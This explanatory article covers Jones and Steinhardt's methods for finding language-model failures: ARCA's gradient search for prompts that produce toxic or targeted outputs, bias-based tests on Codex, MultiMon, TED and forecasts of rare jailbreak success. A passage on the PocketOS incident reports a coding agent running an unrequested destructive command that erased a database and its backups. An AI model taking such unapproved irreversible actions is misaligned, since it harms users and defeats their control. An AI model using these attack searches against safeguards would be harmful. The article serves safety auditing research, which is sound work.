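# Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt's work on finding failures of language models automatically

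## Why failures of language models are hard to find before release

Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt are computer scientists who worked at the University of California, Berkeley, on methods for finding failures of language models automatically. They published these methods with several co-authors between 2022 and 2025. A language model is a program that continues a given text, such as a question, an instruction or the first lines of a computer program. A failure, in this work, is any output that the developer or the user would not want, such as an insult aimed at a public figure or a script that deletes the wrong files. Auditing is the search for such behaviour in a fixed model. Red teaming is the related practice of testing a system by trying to make it behave badly.

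A developer has to decide whether to release a language model after seeing only a tiny share of the output it will go on to produce. This problem, which motivated Jones and Steinhardt's work, remains even though the models they examined, among them GPT-2, Codex and Claude 3, are now old and their scores are out of date.

### How a language model produces text

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text, called the output. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each new token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can use. A decoding rule picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next token.

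Greedy decoding is the simplest such rule: it takes the most probable token at every step. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, define it for a prompt x of m tokens and an output o as

oᵢ = argmax over v of p(v | x₁, …, xₘ, o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁)

The i-th output token is the one with the highest probability given the prompt and the output so far, so the same prompt always gives the same output. Random sampling instead draws each token in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can give many different outputs. Nucleus sampling, a common variant, draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up, say, 95% of the probability.

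A test result holds for a model together with its decoding rule, because the rule affects which failures a tester sees. Suppose that after some prompt a model gives "yes" a probability of 60%, "no" 39% and an insult 1%. Greedy decoding returns "yes" every time. Plain sampling returns the insult about once in a hundred tries, and nucleus sampling at 95% never does, because "yes" and "no" together exceed 95%. Greedy decoding can also return an insult more often than plain sampling does. If the insult has a probability of 10% and hundreds of harmless alternatives each have less, greedy decoding returns the insult every time.

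A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and a whole text can have an embedding too. If two texts have nearly the same embedding, the model has little information to distinguish them. A gradient gives the direction and rate at which a score changes when the numbers fed into the model change slightly. A tester can use it to estimate which change to a prompt would make a certain output more likely, without trying every token in the vocabulary. Computing gradients requires access to the model's internal numbers. Customers of a commercial model usually have only black-box access, which means they can only send prompts and read outputs.

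### What testing misses

Some harmful behaviour is rare. A model that wipes a bank account might do so in almost no ordinary conversation, yet once would be enough. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point to the mismatch of scale: a test set usually holds hundreds or thousands of prompts, while a model in public use answers billions a day. They work with the elicitation probability of a prompt, the chance that this one prompt produces a specified behaviour when the output is sampled at random. If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and each runs once, the chance of at least one failure is

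1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a behaviour on every prompt, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 0.1% chance of showing it, but a billion prompts a day would produce it about a thousand times daily. In real models the probability varies from prompt to prompt, but the 2025 study found that small non-zero probabilities are common, even for prompts that the model refuses on most attempts. Anthropic's summary, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives the example of a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals) that fails thousands of times in testing but works after a million attempts by users.

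A larger test would help with that if its prompts resembled the ones that cause failures, but often they do not, because those prompts can be counterintuitive. Jones, Dragan and colleagues found that GPT-2 continued the string "faire affluent lieu versdu", which is roughly French, with the English words "is of the poor". No tester would think of typing that string, and hardly any user would either, so it is fair to ask how much such a discovery matters. Researchers in 2022 disagreed about this.

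The remaining difficulty is recognizing when different outputs contain the same error. Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, observe that these outputs can look nothing alike. For example, a program can empty a directory with a loop over its files, a single library call or a command to the operating system. A tester who counts how often each exact program appears will get a number close to zero for each and may miss that all three destroy the same data. A person or another program has to identify what the outputs have in common, which running more tests does not do.

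In 2023, Jones and colleagues raised two objections to skipping the search for failures and relying on a filter that checks every answer before the user sees it. A filter wrongly blocks some harmless text, and those mistakes can affect some groups of people more than others. Filtering also adds a delay, which may be too long for a model that steers a car or a robot. Developers can still use filters for an ordinary chatbot, where a short delay matters little, but the objections give them a reason to look for failures before release as well.

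### What a benchmark score leaves out

Language models are usually tested on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. HumanEval, for example, has 164 problems for models that write code. For each problem, the model is given the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, and its program is then run on a few test cases. The score is the share of programs that pass all their test cases. Codex, a code-writing model from OpenAI, scored 32.9% in Jones and Steinhardt's tests.

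The remaining 110 or so programs failed, and the score counts them all the same. A program that doesn't run briefly annoys its user, while one that runs and deletes the home directory does far more harm. A model could improve its score while making more of these harmful errors. Jones and Steinhardt point out that benchmarks identify the inputs on which a model errs, but not what kind of error it makes.

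Failures were easier to find in older machine learning systems. A classifier, which sorts inputs into a few categories, can make only a few kinds of mistake, and a table called a confusion matrix can count each kind, such as cats labelled as dogs. Almost every output of a language model is new, so the same table would have a practically endless number of columns with hardly anything in them.

Benchmarks can still help people find particular kinds of errors. People can read 110 failed programs and sort them by hand. Researchers can also build a benchmark around an error they already suspect, so that the score measures that kind of error. In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) acknowledge that earlier benchmarks had already exposed some of the failures their automatic method found, such as a model's neglect of word order. But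 a benchmark cannot measure an error that nobody thought of when writing it.

### The methods available in 2022

The oldest method is to have people write the tests. It draws on human judgement about what would be harmful, but it is slow and expensive, and it covers only what the writers think of. The standard cautionary example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company took offline in 2016 after users led it to send racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. Templates, which are sentences with gaps that a program fills with different words, produce many more tests with little extra work, but somebody still has to choose the sentence and therefore the failure to look for.

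Other researchers took their prompts from existing text. In 2020, Samuel Gehman and colleagues searched a large text collection for passages that came just before toxic language, and found that a language model given those passages often produced toxic text. This method doesn't require anyone to write tests, and its prompts are things that people really wrote. But it can only test situations that appear in the collection. A request that an AI system delete a company's files, for example, may be missing or too rare to be useful.

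One language model can also be used to write tests for another. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tried this at the AI company DeepMind on a chatbot built from Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They gave a second copy of Gopher the opening of a numbered list headed "List of questions to ask someone" and sampled continuations until they had half a million different questions. The chatbot answered each question, and a smaller model marked 18,444 of the answers, or 3.7%, as offensive.

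The team then tried to make the questions harder. In one version, the prompt also included earlier questions as examples. The probability of choosing a question was proportional to e^(r/0.1), where r is the offensiveness score of the chatbot's answer, from 0 to 1. A question with a score of 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with a score of 0.1. Another version used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, given here for offensive answers from the chatbot. At the most aggressive setting, more than 40% of the chatbot's answers were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

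That is a real discovery that human testers could easily have missed, but it is mostly the same discovery made thousands of times. With a stronger penalty for drifting away from the original question-writing model, reinforcement learning produced questions about as varied and difficult as those of paid human testers. However, 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the plain list prompt and at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning.

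Perez and colleagues acknowledged limits in both of the models they used. The model that writes the questions has biases from its training data, so it seldom brings up some subjects and groups of people. The model that scores the answers makes mistakes. If it flags harmless text, a person can check and discard the result, but if it overlooks a harmful answer, that failure stays hidden. The method is also limited to the type of failure the scorer is designed to detect, such as offensive language. The team later grouped the successful questions by similarity and identified recurring faults, such as jokes repeated from the training data, but only among failures of a type that the scorer already recognised.

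Jones, Dragan and colleagues also objected that sampling natural questions is an inefficient way to find a rare and specific behaviour. If none of half a million questions produces the output, the tester has learned little about where to look next. They proposed searching for the prompt directly, using gradients, and claimed that this took much less computation. Perez and colleagues had already argued that such searches tend to return strings of nonsense, whereas fluent questions represent failures that users might actually encounter. Both points are sound. Natural questions are better for estimating what ordinary users will encounter, while a direct search suits someone who wants to know whether a model can produce a certain output at all. Jones and colleagues, with Perez now among the co-authors, still used a language model to write prompts for their 2025 forecasts, generating 100,000 for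 each dangerous substance they tested.

### The authors and the order of their papers

Jones began this work as a doctoral student at Berkeley, with Steinhardt as his adviser. The Future of Life Institute's *Erik Jones* page describes his aim as making future machine learning systems more predictable, more reliable and closer to what people want. In August 2023 he discussed the need for tools that find failures human testers cannot, in a podcast interview, The Inside View's *Erik Jones on Automatically Auditing Large Language Models* (2023). By February 2025 he had moved to Anthropic, which lists him as a member of its Safeguards Research Team. The team works on automated red teaming and resistance to jailbreaks. Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, founded Transluce with Sarah Schwettmann. It is an independent non-profit laboratory that builds open tools for examining AI systems. In its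 founding letter, which Steinhardt posted in October 2024, Transluce argues that companies should not be the main judges of their own systems' safety because of their commercial conflicts of interest. It also argues that examining models by hand takes too much labour, and that AI should do more of it. In an interview, AI2050's *Community Perspective*, Steinhardt compares the procedure to ordinary science, with a language model suggesting patterns in the data and researchers then checking whether they are real.

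The main papers came out over three years, mostly at the large machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, according to dblp's bibliography page *Erik Jones*. The study of prompts modelled on human cognitive biases appeared at NeurIPS in 2022. ARCA, an algorithm that searches for prompts and outputs together, appeared at ICML in 2023, and MultiMon, which has a language model describe patterns of failure in words, at NeurIPS the same year. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), which came out in June 2024 and appeared at ICML in 2025, turned from single models to several used together. TED, a method for finding words that a model and its users understand differently, appeared at ICLR in 2025 in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025), which reported that asking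 one model for an "enthusiastic" article tended to make the article dishonest.

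## Experiments that look for patterns of error

To search for patterns of error, researchers need guesses about what the errors might be. In 2022, Jones and Steinhardt took theirs from psychological research on cognitive biases, the systematic ways in which people depart from rational judgement. Since the 1970s, Amos Tversky, Daniel Kahneman and others had catalogued these biases by asking people carefully designed questions, without knowing what went on inside the brain. Researchers can question a language model in the same way, with only black-box access.

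The researchers pick a human bias and guess at a matching error in the model. They then alter ordinary prompts to provoke that error while leaving the right answer unchanged. Finally, they check that accuracy falls and that the outputs contain the predicted error. The second check provides most of the evidence, because almost any clutter in a prompt might lower accuracy.

### Four biases tested on Codex

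The framing effect is the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, 600 people face a deadly disease. Most subjects preferred saving 200 of them for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, but preferred the gamble when the same options were described in terms of how many people would die. This led Jones and Steinhardt to the broader hypothesis that irrelevant material in a prompt could determine a model's answer.

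To test it, they put an unrelated function in front of each of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. This function had the opening and description of a different problem, chosen at random, and a one-line body such as `pass`, which does nothing in Python. The real problem followed, and its correct solution was unchanged. With greedy decoding, Codex solved 32.9% of the original problems. The table shows the results for each of the five lines they tried.

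| Line in the irrelevant function | Codex's accuracy | Outputs with the line | Outputs with the line, original prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| `raise NotImplementedError` | 2.4% | 91.7% | 1.4% |
| `pass` | 3.0% | 92.7% | 9.7% |
| `assert False` | 3.3% | 92.7% | 0.0% |
| `return False` | 4.9% | 65.6% | 11.5% |
| `print("Hello world!")` | 10.6% | 62.2% | 0.0% |

On average, Codex's output contained the irrelevant line 81% of the time, compared with 4.5% on the original prompts. CodeGen, a code-writing model from Salesforce, gave similar results.

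Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a starting value. Jones and Steinhardt tested Codex for it by adding to the prompt a function that began like a correct solution and then went wrong, for example with a loop that printed every input. When the prompt also included the first line of the correct solution, Codex's accuracy fell from 47.2% to 29.9%, and 61% of its programs contained the loop. Many of these programs mixed the loop with correct code instead of copying the whole faulty function. Accuracy did not fall when the prompt included no line of the correct solution.

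The researchers used arithmetic to test for the availability heuristic, by which people judge how common something is from how easily it comes to mind. Programmers often square two numbers and then add them, but seldom add them first and then square the sum. Codex's accuracy was 50% on requests in the usual order and 17% on requests in the reverse order. Where reversing the order caused an error, 75% of the outputs were the program for the usual order. The test covered only 12 combinations of operations, so the drop is from six correct programs to two. In a control that placed the description under a suitably named function, accuracy was higher, at 54.1%, but 27.2% of the errors still replaced the rare order with the usual one, and none replaced the usual order with the rare one.

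Attribute substitution means answering an easier question than the one asked. For example, the researchers asked Codex for a function that adds its inputs but is called `product_plus_2`. They started from tasks that Codex already solved, so its accuracy without the misleading name was 100%. With the name, its accuracy was between 4.4% and 4.6%, depending on where the name appeared. In 52% to 80% of cases, Codex wrote the function that the name described.

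### The file-deletion test

Attribute substitution also led Jones and Steinhardt to test for a more dangerous error. When asked for a program that deletes only files meeting several conditions, a model might write a simpler check instead. They asked Codex to write programs that delete every file in a directory that imports all of the Python packages (ready-made code libraries) in a list. They drew ten random lists at each length from one to six packages and sorted the resulting programs by hand.

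Codex was right on 90% of prompts with one or two packages. With three or more, it wrongly deleted files on at least 80% of prompts. Some programs deleted any file that imported at least one of the packages, and others checked only for the first package on the list. Checking only for the first package became more common as the lists grew.

The sharp change between two packages and three is hard to interpret. A request with one package contains no combined condition, and prompts with two packages said "both" while longer ones said "all of", so some of the jump could come from the wording. The wording would not explain why Codex relied more on the first package as lists grew from three to six, as the hypothesis predicted. When the researchers rewrote the request as a description under a function name, many wrongful deletions remained, but far more of the programs failed harmlessly, for instance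 by producing an endless string of imports.

Coding agents, which run commands as well as write them, have since deleted real data. In April 2026 an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, erased the live database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and its backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, and had run a destructive command nobody requested. The company's founder, Crane, blamed the systems around the model more than the model itself. The hosting service, Railway, let one API call wipe a storage volume without confirmation, the backups were on the same volume, and the access tokens had broad permissions.

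The cause differs from that of the Codex error. Codex had an explicit request to delete certain files and wrote a condition that was too loose, whereas nobody had asked the PocketOS agent to delete anything. (An agent's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the missing confirmation and the misplaced backups don't depend on it.) *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats such cases as a problem of authorization, not capability, because an agent can finish its task correctly and still do damage through steps the user never approved. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) lists irreversible actions by agents from several vendors and studies instructions that leave out important details, though the Codex prompts left none out.

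*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) includes a more recent test that is closer to the 2022 one, and found that agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management cases. That figure covers changes of any kind, so it does not measure how often a current agent confuses "all" with "any".

### How far the comparison with people goes

Jones and Steinhardt used people as a reference system, one similar enough to a model to suggest how it might fail. Codex need not reason like a person to produce their results, and they offered a simpler explanation for some of them. Codex learned to predict code as it appears on GitHub, where a function's body may match its name more often than its description, and one unfinished function may often follow another. They did not measure how common these patterns are, but if they are common, a model that predicted GitHub files perfectly would make some of the same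 "errors". Jones and Steinhardt replied that the failures are worth documenting whichever behaviour one calls correct. That is a good answer for users, who get the wrong program either way, but it gives little support to a psychological interpretation of the failures.

Jones and Steinhardt's attempt to repeat a human anchoring study on GPT-3, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI, is weaker evidence. They asked the model for 14 quantities, such as the length of the Mississippi, after stating that the answer was greater or less than a number 20% or 50% away from the true value. The reported percentages work out to 56 answers, of which 23 (41%) were gibberish, 20 moved towards the anchor, 6 moved away and 7 did not change. The revised estimate matched the anchor exactly 67% of the time, which looks more like the copying of `pass` than like a person adjusting too little.

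GPT-3 responded more like people do on the disease problem, which the researchers tested in 704 versions. When the chance of saving everyone was below one half, it chose the gamble 11.3% of the time if the options described lives saved and 60.0% of the time if they described deaths. When the chance was higher, it mostly chose the gamble under both wordings.

Later researchers have tested many more biases, mostly with questions about decisions instead of code. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, wrote 30,000 tests for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of the 20 models they tested. Each test has two versions of a decision. In an anchoring test, a manager chooses what share of a budget to spend, and one version first asks whether the share should be more than a given figure, such as 87%.

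Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, put 30 of these tests to seven newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. This is not a rerun of the Codex experiments, but it does test whether human biases still predict how models err. The score for each test is

s = k × (average choice with the manipulation − average choice without it) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of answer options and k is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. A score of zero means that the manipulation made no difference on average.

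Only anchoring went in the same direction as in humans, with an average score of +0.163, a shift of about 16 percentage points on a scale from 0% to 100%. The framing effect was reversed, at −0.336. Loss aversion, escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing project because of what one has already put into it) and confirmation bias also leaned in the opposite direction from humans in all seven models, but five tests per bias were too few for Kraishan to establish those reversals reliably. Extra reasoning before the answer did not reliably reduce any bias. Telling the models to restate the numbers in the prompt lowered anchoring on all five tests, but only by 0.015 on average, which could be chance.

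These reversals complicate the 2022 method, because a tester looking for the specific human error would miss them. The model is still responding to wording that should not matter, so a tester who looked only for sensitivity to wording would record them as failures. Kraishan concludes that auditors should measure biases in both directions, which seems right.

Some apparent biases may also be imitations of published experiments. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested the framing effect on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. When the prompt did not name the experiment, the model nearly always took the sure option and the effect was close to zero. When it did, the difference between the two wordings rose to 62 percentage points on the classic scenario and 79 on newly invented ones. Memory of the original figures cannot explain the larger effect on new scenarios, but the model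 may have learned how such an experiment is supposed to turn out.

The finding about misleading function names has held up better. *When Names Disappear* (2025) changed the names inside programs without changing what the programs did, and the accuracy of nearly all the models it tested dropped by double digits. The training data is again a likely cause. With the original names, models sometimes reproduced a memorized output even after the correct answer had changed, and they did this far less often once the names were altered.

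### MultiMon: letting a model name the pattern

The 2022 method needs a person to supply the hypothesis, whereas MultiMon, which Tong and colleagues built in 2023, derives it from data. MultiMon looks for failures in CLIP, a model that turns text into embeddings that many image generators use. If two sentences differ in meaning but get nearly the same embedding, a generator will tend to produce the same picture for both, and at least one picture will be wrong.

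MultiMon compares all pairs of sentences in a large collection. Among the pairs that clearly differ in meaning according to a separate language model's embeddings, it keeps the 150 that CLIP treats as most alike. GPT-4 reads these pairs, describes the patterns it finds and writes new examples of each. MultiMon found 14 systematic failures, such as ignoring negation or confusing "a few" with "many". Without the collected pairs, language models came up with only 2 of the 14, so GPT-4 did not simply recall the patterns from training.

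The researchers then ran 100 of the new pairs through four image generators. Two of them judged the pictures without knowing which method had produced each pair. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with 20.5% for a baseline that gave GPT-4 random pairs to generalize from.

### TED: style words with unexpected effects

TED (Thesaurus Error Detector) applies a similar idea to words that describe style. A user who asks for an "enthusiastic" article expects energy, not falsehoods. TED compares a thesaurus of words that change a model's output in similar ways with a thesaurus of words that people expect to do so.

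To build the model's thesaurus, Jones and colleagues first ask for an article in a given style, such as "enthusiastic", and keep the output. They then take the same request without the style word and calculate how its embedding would have to change to make the enthusiastic output more likely:

e(w) = ∇ log p(o_w | x)

Here x is the plain request, o_w is the output written with the style word w, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the embedding of the first token the user typed. Averaging this gradient over 100 requests gives each word a vector that represents its effect. If the vectors for two words point in nearly the same direction, TED predicts that the words change outputs in similar ways. For Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, two words counted as similar if their vectors' cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions) was at least 0.98, and as dissimilar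 if it was below −0.5.

Ten paid annotators produced the human thesaurus. For each pair of words, three of them judged whether asking for one quality should produce more of the other. A judgement counted only if all three agreed. To save money, the researchers collected labels only for the 1,260 pairs, out of 27,084, that the model's thesaurus had marked as similar or dissimilar.

TED makes a prediction from each clash between the thesauruses. If the model treats two words as similar but people find the link unexpected, TED predicts an unexpected side effect. If people expect text with one quality to have the other but the model's thesaurus lists them as dissimilar, TED predicts an inadequate update, such as a "thorough" report that isn't detailed. The researchers tested up to 30 clashes of each kind on 100 requests each. GPT-4 compared the styled text with a plain version, and the success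 rate was the share of requests on which the predicted change appeared.

For Llama 3 8B's writing, with human labels, the side effects TED predicted had an average success rate of 79.7%, compared with 48.1% for a baseline that chose pairs from the human judgements alone. A judge picking at random between two similar texts would score about 50%, so the baseline's score does not mean that half of all surprising side effects are real. The gap between the methods is better evidence that the gradients add information, as is the share of pairs that succeeded at least 90% of the time, which was 57% for TED and 10% for the baseline.

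When asked for "enthusiastic" writing, Llama produced text that GPT-4 judged more "dishonest" than its plain writing in 97% of comparisons. This is a relative measure, so it does not mean that 97% of the articles contained lies. In one example, an enthusiastic article about the James Webb Space Telescope presented water vapour in the atmosphere of Mars as a new discovery and a possible sign of life.

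TED was much worse at predicting inadequate updates. On the same task and with the same kind of labels, TED's success rate averaged 28.0% for Llama, compared with 12.2% for the baseline, and no pair reached 90%. The reported margin of error implies that TED's average is based on only about three pairs. Either such failures are rarer or, as the authors also suggest, TED raises more false alarms when it looks for them.

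All these scores depend on GPT-4's judgement, so the researchers compared it with that of three people on 200 examples. The three people all agreed on 75% of the examples, and on those GPT-4 agreed with them 97% of the time. Across all 200, GPT-4 matched the majority slightly less often than an individual annotator did. The high agreement therefore comes from the clearer cases, and words like "dishonest" or "unpleasant" will produce many less clear ones.

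In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Jones later worked with Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) on a method that searches for categories of ordinary query that make a model break its character specification, a list of principles such as not being sexist. The method needs only black-box access, whereas TED needs a model's internal numbers. Across seven models and 12 principles, its two search algorithms outperformed random sampling. They found, for example, that GPT-4.1-Mini recommended illegal weapons when asked for lists of prison survival items.

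## ARCA, a search for prompts and outputs that reveal failures

ARCA, which Jones and colleagues published in 2023, searches for single cases of failure rather than the errors that MultiMon and TED look for, which recur across many prompts. An auditor writes a formula for the target behaviour, and the algorithm searches for a prompt that makes the model produce that behaviour. The name stands for Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent. "Autoregressive" refers to models that produce each token from the ones before it, and coordinate ascent means raising a score by changing one variable at a time.

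### Turning a behaviour into a search problem

The auditor's formula is the auditing objective φ(x, o), which scores a prompt x and an output o together. To find French prompts with English outputs, it can be French(x) + English(o), where each term scores the language of a text. To find a prompt for one specific output, φ is 1 when o is that output and 0 otherwise. The search problem is then

maximize φ(x, o) over all x and o, subject to f(x) = o

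where f(x) is the model's greedy output for x. Without this condition, the search could pair any French text with any English text, whether or not the model would ever connect them.

The condition causes trouble because a slight change to the numbers that represent the prompt usually leaves the greedy output as it was, and now and then switches it abruptly to something else, so there is no gradient to follow. Jones and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a reward for outputs that the model considers probable:

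maximize φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

Here p(o | x) is the probability of the whole output given the prompt, and λ sets how much it counts.

If that probability is above 0.5, o must be the greedy output. The probability of o is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and none of these is larger than 1, so each must also be above 0.5. The probabilities of all possible tokens at each step add up to 1, so every other token has a probability below 0.5, and greedy decoding picks each token of o in turn.

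Greedy decoding can also return an output with a much lower probability. If an output has three tokens with a probability of 0.4 each, its total probability is only 0.064, but greedy decoding still returns it if every rival token is below 0.4. Jones and colleagues found that this happened often, and ARCA checks the original condition directly before it returns a result.

ARCA searches over prompts and outputs together, so it can change the output directly. For example, it can put an English word into the output and then look for French text that leads to it, which helps when the behaviour is rare. Searching over prompts alone was possible, since each prompt has only one greedy output, but that search could change the output only by changing the prompt.

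### How ARCA picks each token

ARCA fills every position in the prompt and the output with a random token. It then visits the positions in turn and does the following at each one:

1. It estimates the score that the pair would have with each token of the vocabulary in that position.
2. It computes the exact score for the 32 tokens with the best estimates.
3. It keeps the token with the highest exact score.
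4. It stops if φ is above a chosen threshold and o is the model's greedy output for x.

If it has not stopped after 50 rounds through all the positions, it reports failure.

The estimates greatly reduce the number of times the model has to run. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so computing every exact score would take about 50,000 runs per position, or 300,000 for one round through a three-token prompt and a three-token output. ARCA uses 65 runs per position: one ordinary run, 32 runs with gradients and 32 to compute exact scores. Runs with gradients take more computation, but the computer can do them together as a batch. Successful searches with three-token outputs took an average of 11.5 seconds on a single graphics processor.

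To estimate the effect of putting token v in position i of the output, ARCA splits the log-probability:

log p(o | x) = log p(o₁ … oᵢ₋₁, v | x) + log p(oᵢ₊₁ … oₙ | x, o₁ … oᵢ₋₁, v)

The term before the plus sign covers the output up to and including v. One run gives it exactly for every candidate, because a language model always computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The term after the plus sign is about the later tokens, whose probabilities depend on v, and its exact value would take a separate run for each candidate. ARCA estimates this term together with φ:

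estimate(v) = e_v · (average of the gradients at 32 random tokens) + constant

Here e_v is the embedding of v, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. A single matrix multiplication computes this for the whole vocabulary.

Earlier methods relied on the gradient alone, which misses how likely the model is to produce each output token. The model uses an output token's embedding only to predict the text after it, so the gradient of log p measures only how the token affects later tokens. No text follows the last output token, so its gradient is exactly zero and all 50,000 candidates look equally probable.

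Earlier methods also took the gradient at the token currently in the position. That gradient best predicts the effect of small changes, but most other tokens are far from the current one. Jones and colleagues conjectured that averaging gradients taken at random tokens makes the estimate less noisy and more accurate across the vocabulary. They did not prove this, but their experiments support it.

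### Tests against AutoPrompt and GBDA

The researchers tested ARCA on a 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and compared it with two existing methods, AutoPrompt and GBDA. Like ARCA, AutoPrompt ranks the vocabulary and scores the best candidates exactly, but its ranking uses a single gradient at the current token. GBDA uses gradients to adjust a set of probabilities over the vocabulary for each position, then takes the most probable token in each.

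One group of tests fixed the output, and each method had to find a prompt that would produce it. The prompt could not share tokens with the output, which ruled out copying. The outputs included 592 three-token phrases from online comments that at least half of the human annotators had judged toxic. Each method made five attempts per phrase, with prompts of two to eight tokens.

All three methods failed on three-token phrases more often than they succeeded. For some phrases, there may be no prompt that makes them the greedy output. The researchers therefore also reported a normalised success rate, which counts only the phrases for which at least one method found a prompt. On GPT-2 it was 58% for ARCA, 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA. This rate compares the methods fairly, but it doesn't show how often ARCA finds a prompt when one exists, because it excludes any phrase that all three methods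 missed, even if a prompt for it exists.

The researchers also searched for prompts that produce the names of the 100 US senators serving in October 2022. They repeated the test with only lowercase prompts because many nonsensical results were lists of capitalized words.

| Model | Prompts allowed | ARCA | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Any tokens | 72% | 58% |
| GPT-2 | Lowercase only | 55% | 30% |
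| GPT-J | Any tokens | 58% | 50% |
| GPT-J | Lowercase only | 41% | 26% |

GBDA never got above 5%. Some of the prompts revealed factual errors. GPT-2 continued "Oklahoma Senator" with John Cornyn, who represents Texas, and "Florida governor" with Rick Scott, who no longer held that office. When the output is fixed, ARCA changes only prompt tokens. It uses no exact term for these, so its lead over AutoPrompt in these tests comes from averaging the gradients.

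The exact term mattered when the methods searched for the prompt and output together. One task was to find harmless prompts with toxic outputs. Every prompt token had to have a toxicity probability below 1%, and at least one output token had to be above 50%. ARCA reliably found such pairs, including prompts about celebrities that GPT-2 completed with insults or false accusations of crimes. AutoPrompt never met the toxicity condition. It also found no French or German prompts with English outputs, while ARCA found some. AutoPrompt's designers built it to find prompts, so its failure here is better evidence of the exact term's value than of how well AutoPrompt does the task it was built for.

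Prompts found on one model sometimes work on another, which could help an auditor who has only black-box access to the second. Jones and colleagues took 100 three-token prompts that had produced toxic phrases on GPT-2 and gave them to GPT-3. It produced the same phrase for 4 of them, the same first token for 50, and toxic text of some kind for about 20. However, the search did not require the prompts to be harmless, and many in a random sample were obscene or insulting. The researchers did not report how often GPT-3 produced toxic text in response to other crude prompts, so it is hard to tell how much of the 20% reflects a failure that the two models share.

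### Weaknesses of the search

Many of ARCA's prompts were gibberish. To make them more natural, the researchers added the average log-probability of the prompt's own tokens to the objective and required prompts to begin with set words, such as "She said". Even without these additions, prompts found on GPT-J were more natural than those found on GPT-2, as measured by the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to them. Better models may yield more readable prompts, but this comparison covers only two models.

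ARCA also exploits mistakes in the objective. When the researchers scored toxicity with a neural network, the search found text that the network scored wrongly. They switched to a measure that adds up a separate score for each token. This measure is harder to exploit, but it misses any meaning that depends on a combination of words. Some of the prompts about celebrities that it scored as non-toxic already read like the start of an accusation.

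ARCA needs gradients, so it does not work with black-box access. Jones and colleagues listed black-box auditing among the tasks they had not solved.

If ARCA finds no prompt that produces a behaviour, this proves very little about whether one exists. The search may have reached a point where no change to a single token helps, or the right prompt may be longer than the length the auditor chose. Even a perfect search would cover only greedy outputs, while many deployed models sample their outputs at random.

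### Forecasting failures that have not appeared yet

In their 2025 study of rare behaviours, Jones and colleagues add that a search can also find failures too rare ever to come up in practice. Their alternative is to forecast how likely a failure is when many people use the model. The forecast starts from the elicitation probability of each test prompt. If every prompt had a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the risk of at least one failure would be

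1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000 ≈ 1% over 1,000 prompts

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 63% over 100,000 prompts

In practice some prompts are much riskier than others, and the riskiest often account for most of the danger. The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, suggests that the highest scores will often follow a straight line:

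log S(ψ) = aψ + b

S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend it to the point where S(ψ) is 1/n to forecast the highest score among n prompts.

For example, suppose that the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1%. Then −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. On a straight line, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so the riskiest prompt in 100,000 would have an elicitation probability of about 13%.

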